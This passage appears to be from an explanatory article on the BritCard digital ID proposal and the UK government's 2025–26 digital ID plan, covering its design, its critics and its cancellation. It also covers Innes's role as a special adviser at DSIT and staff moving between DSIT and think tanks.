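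Labour Together's BritCard paper proposed a one-off programme to find people with a legal claim to be in the country and help them establish it, with in-person support and an independent route of appeal. The programme would have helped many of the Windrush victims, but the card itself would not. BritCard credentials would go automatically to people already in the passport or immigration databases, and the government's records didn't show the Windrush generation's rights. The state could run the same programme without BritCard and issue free passports instead.

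A compulsory card could also make mistakes more damaging. eVisas are the closest existing test, because many migrants have no other way to prove their status. the3million (2025), which campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, told MPs that technical errors had left people "essentially stripped" of their immigration status. The Home Affairs Committee has noted warnings of "another Windrush" if eVisa records stay inaccurate or people fall out of the system. Amnesty International UK's *Submission to the Home Affairs Committee* raises the concern that such a system gives the state more control and leaves the individual with more of the risk.

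At present, a British citizen whose record contains an error can usually still show an employer a passport. Under BritCard, the same error could stop that person from starting work until someone corrected it. The appeal route would therefore be one of the most important parts of the design, but the BritCard paper included no time limit for decisions and no rule allowing people to work while they waited.

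Only 6 per cent of those polled chose a lower risk of wrongful immigration enforcement as an advantage of digital identity, while 29 per cent chose deterring illegal workers.

### Surveillance

Big Brother Watch objected to the plan on civil liberties grounds in *Beware BritCard. Digital ID will turn Britain into a papers, please society* (2025). Clive Lewis, a Labour MP, called the plan a ready-made surveillance state for Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK.

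Innes and colleagues proposed leaving data with the departments that already hold it, showing users what they were sharing, and letting employers confirm someone's right to work without seeing their nationality. These measures would protect users against a nosy employer or a thief, but less so against the government, which would receive a record of each check.

The BritCard paper is vague about what that record would contain, so it is unclear how intrusive it would be. A simple count of each business's checks would reveal little about workers, but a dishonest employer could inflate it by scanning the same phone ten times. To prevent this, the system would need to distinguish between workers, and the Home Office could end up with a list of who applied for which job and when.

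Whitley worried that once the system could log right-to-work checks, a future government could find a well-meaning reason to log others, such as age checks for alcohol. The BritCard proposal had already suggested expanding the card's use to control access to welfare benefits as it rolled out.

Innes answered the objection about Farage in an interview with O'Malley. She argued that an oppressive government could build its own ID system anyway, so it would be better to build one now with legal and technical limits. She added that people have less reason to vote for authoritarians when the state works well. But she underrates how much time and effort it takes to build a new system. A government that inherited a working one, with most adults enrolled, could change the law and start using it for something else within months.

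### People without phones or documents

Estimates of how many people might struggle with BritCard vary widely, partly because they count different things. Rennie, in *A quick fix on UK digital identity will do more harm*, gives a figure of 2.8 million people without a smartphone. Coleman counts 11 million adults with neither a passport nor a driving licence. Both work for identity companies, but Coleman had also spent years in government researching how people prove who they are. Coleman recalls that some benefit claimants brought ring binders full of papers to the Jobcentre and still lacked the one document the system required.

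Innes and her colleagues recommended a printed or smartcard version of the BritCard for people without phones, face-to-face help at Jobcentres and councils, and monthly figures on whether the card was reaching people without identity documents. The printed version largely solves the problem of not having a smartphone. Missing documents are a harder problem, because someone still has to decide what evidence to accept, and a looser standard would make fraud easier. The suggested timetable left only six months between the launch and compulsory use.

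### The existing identity market

Private companies already sell digital right-to-work checks under government standards. Laura Foster of techUK, the industry's trade association, told the Home Affairs Committee that the wider digital verification sector employs more than 11,000 people and contributes £2 billion to the economy. Rennie argued that the government should set the rules and leave operations to companies, and that a central system would create a single point of failure. Rennie also asked who would pay for employers to connect BritCard to their personnel records, a cost the BritCard paper didn't include.

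The proposal left some room for companies by letting people keep the credential in a certified private wallet, but its examples were Apple's and Google's wallets, which would do little to reassure British firms. It also called for a law requiring businesses to use only BritCard for these checks, with a free government app. About 23 per cent of employers used a commercial provider, and the proposal treated the fees as a problem because an employer might pay to check a British recruit but check a migrant's eVisa for free.

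Whitley offered some support for a simpler system, noting that a freelancer could in theory have to prove the same facts to 49 providers. A free check would be better for that person and for most small employers, but it would also take away much of the industry's right-to-work business. Only months earlier, Innes had called the industry "crucial" to making digital identity work.

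## Special adviser at DSIT and the fate of the digital identity plan

DSIT (2025) named Innes in its return of special advisers' meetings for July to September 2025, so she was a special adviser there by the end of September. Kendall became science secretary on 5 September, so if she hired Innes, as Guido Fawkes reported, Innes must have started later that month. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026) lists Innes among Kendall's five special advisers on 31 March 2026. She was in the second of four pay bands, below one senior colleague, Matt Bevington.

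None of these sources specifies which policy areas she covered at DSIT. Digital identity is a reasonable guess, but her brief at Labour Together had been wider, and the department's five advisers had many other areas to divide among them.

The department's 2025 transparency return lists no meetings between Innes and senior media figures, and DSIT (2026) recorded no gifts to her for January to March 2026. These records reveal very little about her work. Under the UK government's *Special advisers’ gifts and hospitality received, and meetings with Senior Media Figures* (2024), departments must publish advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings with media proprietors, editors and senior executives. An adviser's meetings with technology companies or former think tank colleagues need not appear in these returns.

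### What a special adviser may do

According to the Cabinet Office, special advisers serve the prime minister and the whole government as well as the minister who appointed them. They may comment on the advice that officials prepare, but their code of conduct forbids them to suppress it or replace it with their own. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, they also can't authorise public spending, manage permanent civil servants or exercise legal powers. Innes could argue for a digital identity scheme inside the government, but only ministers could adopt one.

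Departments don't normally advertise special adviser jobs, according to the Institute for Government. New advisers must pass security clearance and declare any conflicts of interest to the department's most senior official. The official treats these declarations in confidence, and the department publishes an interest only if it is relevant to the role.

### From announcement to cancellation

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the digital identity scheme on 26 September 2025. The ID would be mandatory for right-to-work checks by the end of the parliament, according to the Institute for Government's *The government's digital ID plan*. The law firm Pinsent Masons described a system based on One Login and the GOV.UK Wallet, with physical alternatives for people without smartphones.

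DSIT led the work at first, and Kendall (2025) wrote to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee about the programme on the day of the announcement. Less than four weeks later, on 23 October, the government moved control to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK's ‘top priority’ digital ID project moved from tech to coordinating ministry* (2025). The UK government's *Machinery of government* made the Cabinet Office responsible for policy, legislation and strategic oversight, and left DSIT with technical design, building and delivery.

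Just under three million people signed a petition against the plan, according to the Institute for Government's *Digital ID cards*. In January 2026 the government gave up on making the ID compulsory. Employers would still have to check workers digitally, but nobody would have to hold the government's ID to pass. *Digital ID: what's changed?* (Full Fact, 2026) quotes Starmer telling MPs: "There will be checks, they will be digital and they will be mandatory." The revised plan was close to what Iosad of TBI had suggested to the Home Affairs Committee.

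In March the government consulted on a voluntary, free ID that people would keep in the GOV.UK Wallet. It also planned a People's Panel, similar to a citizens' assembly, to test opinion further. In May it announced a Digital Access to Services Bill. The Home Affairs Committee published its report, *Mandatory to manageable*, on 20 May. Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) reports that a cross-party committee, presumably the Home Affairs Committee, called the scheme a "fiasco".

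Burnham won the Labour leadership on 17 July, and a spokesperson announced the next day that he would scrap the scheme on taking office. He had been responsible for introducing ID cards as a junior Home Office minister in the 2000s. Dunlop and Rutter recall in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising* that, within days of Starmer's announcement, he warned that the new plan could also take up a lot of time and never materialise.

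Officials working on the scheme learned of the decision from the announcement, and the Cabinet Office's top civil servant apologised to them, according to PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026). Insiders told the site that the government had spent about £15 million. Burnham wanted to put the savings towards a cut in VAT on household energy bills, but there may have been little to save. The scheme had no specific funding, and Dunlop and Rutter concluded that there was nothing to redeploy. Burnham's spokesperson replied that departments would have paid for it from existing budgets and could now spend that money on the tax cut. Any savings could hardly pay for a permanent tax cut, since much of the scheme's cost would have come in the first few years.

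The cancellation left most of the underlying technology in place. The new government remained committed to the GOV.UK app, One Login and the Wallet, and expected to issue a digital driving licence soon. Private companies still sell identity checks. The National Audit Office counted 64 certified services from 47 providers in the official register at the end of June 2026.

### How closely the plan followed BritCard

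| | BritCard, June 2025 | Government plan, September 2025 | Government plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Required for new jobs and tenancies | Required to prove the right to work | Voluntary, though right-to-work checks would be digital |
| Main purpose | Enforcing migration rules and protecting people who lack proof of their rights | Preventing illegal working | Easier access to public services |
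| Technology | One Login and GOV.UK Wallet | One Login and GOV.UK Wallet | One Login and GOV.UK Wallet |

The September plan resembled BritCard on all three points, but the shared technology is the weakest evidence that BritCard influenced it. spiked's *Labour’s rush to digital ID reveals the idiocy of the technocrats* (2025), a hostile opinion piece, credits Innes with the "shortcut" of adapting One Login and the government's wallet. But the government had announced in January 2025, five months before BritCard was published, that people would be able to keep a driving licence on their phones, so anyone designing a national ID that year would probably have started with the same systems.

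The combination of compulsion and immigration enforcement is more distinctive, though not new. *The Great Enabler*, two years earlier, had proposed right-to-work checks without making the wallet compulsory. But in 2004 the Blair government's identity card scheme had put tackling illegal working first among its objectives, and its proposals included a power to make registration compulsory later.

By March 2026 the plan had moved away from BritCard and looked more like *The Great Enabler*, with a voluntary wallet and an emphasis on convenience. This version demanded less of citizens but was harder to build. According to the National Audit Office, joining up services requires the government to verify that people are who they claim to be, match each person to the right record in a given system, and then link that record to their records elsewhere. For a right-to-work check, the government needs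 to verify someone and find them in the passport or immigration database. To spare people from giving the same information to the tax and benefits offices, it would also have to link records that departments keep in different formats, often with errors.

BritCard's estimated cost was also much lower than the official programme's. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, estimated that the official programme could cost £1.8 billion over the three years to 2028–29. That is more than four times the BritCard paper's highest set-up estimate and three years of running costs combined. The comparison is rough because the government's scheme was broader and its design unfinished, but it adds to the doubts about BritCard's estimate.

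The plan's failure also counts against BritCard's political strategy of starting with immigration checks and expanding later. Starmer began similarly, and PoliticsHome reported that Labour MPs blamed the early emphasis on illegal migration for obscuring the benefits to ordinary voters. But the strategy didn't get a fair test. Dunlop and Rutter describe a plan that No 10 developed in secret, without a budget or much supporting analysis, and that Starmer left out of his speech to the Labour conference a few days later. The government also never explained why employers who ignored paper documents would check digital ones. BritCard had at least tried to answer that question, with its comparison of checks and payrolls.

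### Innes's influence on the plan

If Innes influenced the September plan, she most likely did so through BritCard, before she joined the government. She had worked for Kendall for three weeks at most when Starmer announced the plan, and No 10 was the main force behind it. Dunlop and Rutter describe the prime minister's office as "seemingly desperate" for a measure against irregular migration. BritCard, published more than three months before the announcement by a think tank close to the party, offered one. Someone in No 10 had very probably read it, but no published document shows that the plan came from BritCard.

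Others had also campaigned for digital identity, so Guido Fawkes's description of Innes as the "primary campaigner" is hard to justify. Blair had campaigned for it since 2023, sometimes with Hague. In April 2025, a group of Labour MPs called for digital ID cards, partly to enforce the rules against illegal working, which was BritCard's main argument when it appeared two months later. The Tony Blair Institute published another paper in favour two days before Starmer spoke, with Jo Puddick and Ryan Wain as contributors.

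Other people from Labour Together also worked in government. Josh Simons, a former director of the think tank, was a junior minister in the Cabinet Office and spoke for the scheme at a parliamentary hearing in December 2025. Biometric Update later relayed a report that he would become minister for digital reform. Morgan Wild, BritCard's co-author, was a special adviser at the Department for Work and Pensions by March 2026. He was still at the think tank when the Institute for Government held a panel on Starmer's plan, so he can't have helped to prepare the announcement as a government adviser. People who had supported BritCard, or had led the think tank behind it, were therefore working in at least three departments while the government revised its plan.

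Innes's work after the announcement is harder to establish. DSIT soon lost control of the policy, but it kept the technical work, and special advisers can contribute beyond their own department. According to Dunlop and Rutter, Kendall was the first minister to try to rescue the plan by presenting it as voluntary. Innes may therefore have helped her minister retreat from a central part of her own proposal. She may equally have argued against the retreat or worked on something else. Governments rarely publish the advice ministers receive, and no published advice from Innes shows which of these she did.

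### Staff moving between TBI and DSIT

Critics have a wider concern about how close DSIT was to the organisations that wanted to shape its policies. In March 2026, the news site openDemocracy reported that TBI and the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford, had sent senior staff to work in the department (Shone 2026, *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*). The cases concerned AI policy, not digital identity.

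One was Laura Gilbert, who had led the government's AI programme. Shone reported that TBI had hired Gilbert and then seconded her straight back to her old job, a potential loophole in the rules against former officials lobbying their old colleagues. Gilbert told openDemocracy that she had returned briefly, on secondment from the Ellison Institute, to hand over to her interim replacement. TBI said that she had agreed to help transfer her team into DSIT. OpenUK's speaker profile, *Dr Laura Gilbert*, supports her account of who employed her, listing her main post as head of AI for government at the Ellison Institute, with one day a week on secondment to TBI and another to DSIT.

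The other case involving TBI was that of Tom Westgarth, who co-wrote the 2023 AI report to which Innes contributed. TBI paid for Westgarth to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. Shone reported that he claimed on LinkedIn to have played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In the parts of his profile that openDemocracy quotes, Westgarth writes about "delivering" the plan, a weaker claim, but also mentions giving "strategic steer" on its priorities. TBI replied that the secondment was public knowledge because Westgarth had announced it at the time.

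Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, said that people from TBI and the Ellison Institute should not be helping to write technology policy. He wanted the government to prioritise British open-source software and feared that it was locking the country into dependence on large technology companies. A government spokesperson said that ministers made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry, and that the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to everyone on secondment.

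Innes had left TBI almost two years before joining DSIT, and the government paid her as an openly political appointee. A secondee, by contrast, may still be paid by an organisation with an interest in the policy and can expect to return to it. The concern that does apply to Innes is that ministers may hear too much from people with similar views. Emily Middleton also went from Labour Together to DSIT, where she became a senior civil servant after Labour took office. She had been on secondment to the think tank and very probably co-wrote *AI-pocalypse?* with Innes.

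### After Kendall's departure

Kendall stopped being science secretary on 20 July 2026, the day Burnham became prime minister. A special adviser's appointment ends automatically when the appointing minister leaves the post, so Innes's must have ended by that day. Advisers in this position receive severance pay, which they must repay if another minister appoints them.

Burnham's government then divided DSIT's responsibilities. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* reports that digital delivery and online safety went to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, along with what remained of the digital identity work. Research went to the new business department. Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI, working across the business department and the Cabinet Office, and was given an AI taskforce to lead. This brought AI policy closer to the prime minister but separated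 it from digital government. The Institute for Government argued that DSIT had been "a department that made sense".

Advisers sometimes follow their minister to a new department. Three who appear in DSIT's return for summer 2025 were working for Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, at the business department by March 2026. Kendall's official biography lists no later ministerial post, so Innes could not follow her to another department. The last official list to include Innes is dated 31 March 2026, and her next job is not publicly documented. If another minister has hired her and she stays in post, she should appear in the Cabinet Office's list for March 2027.
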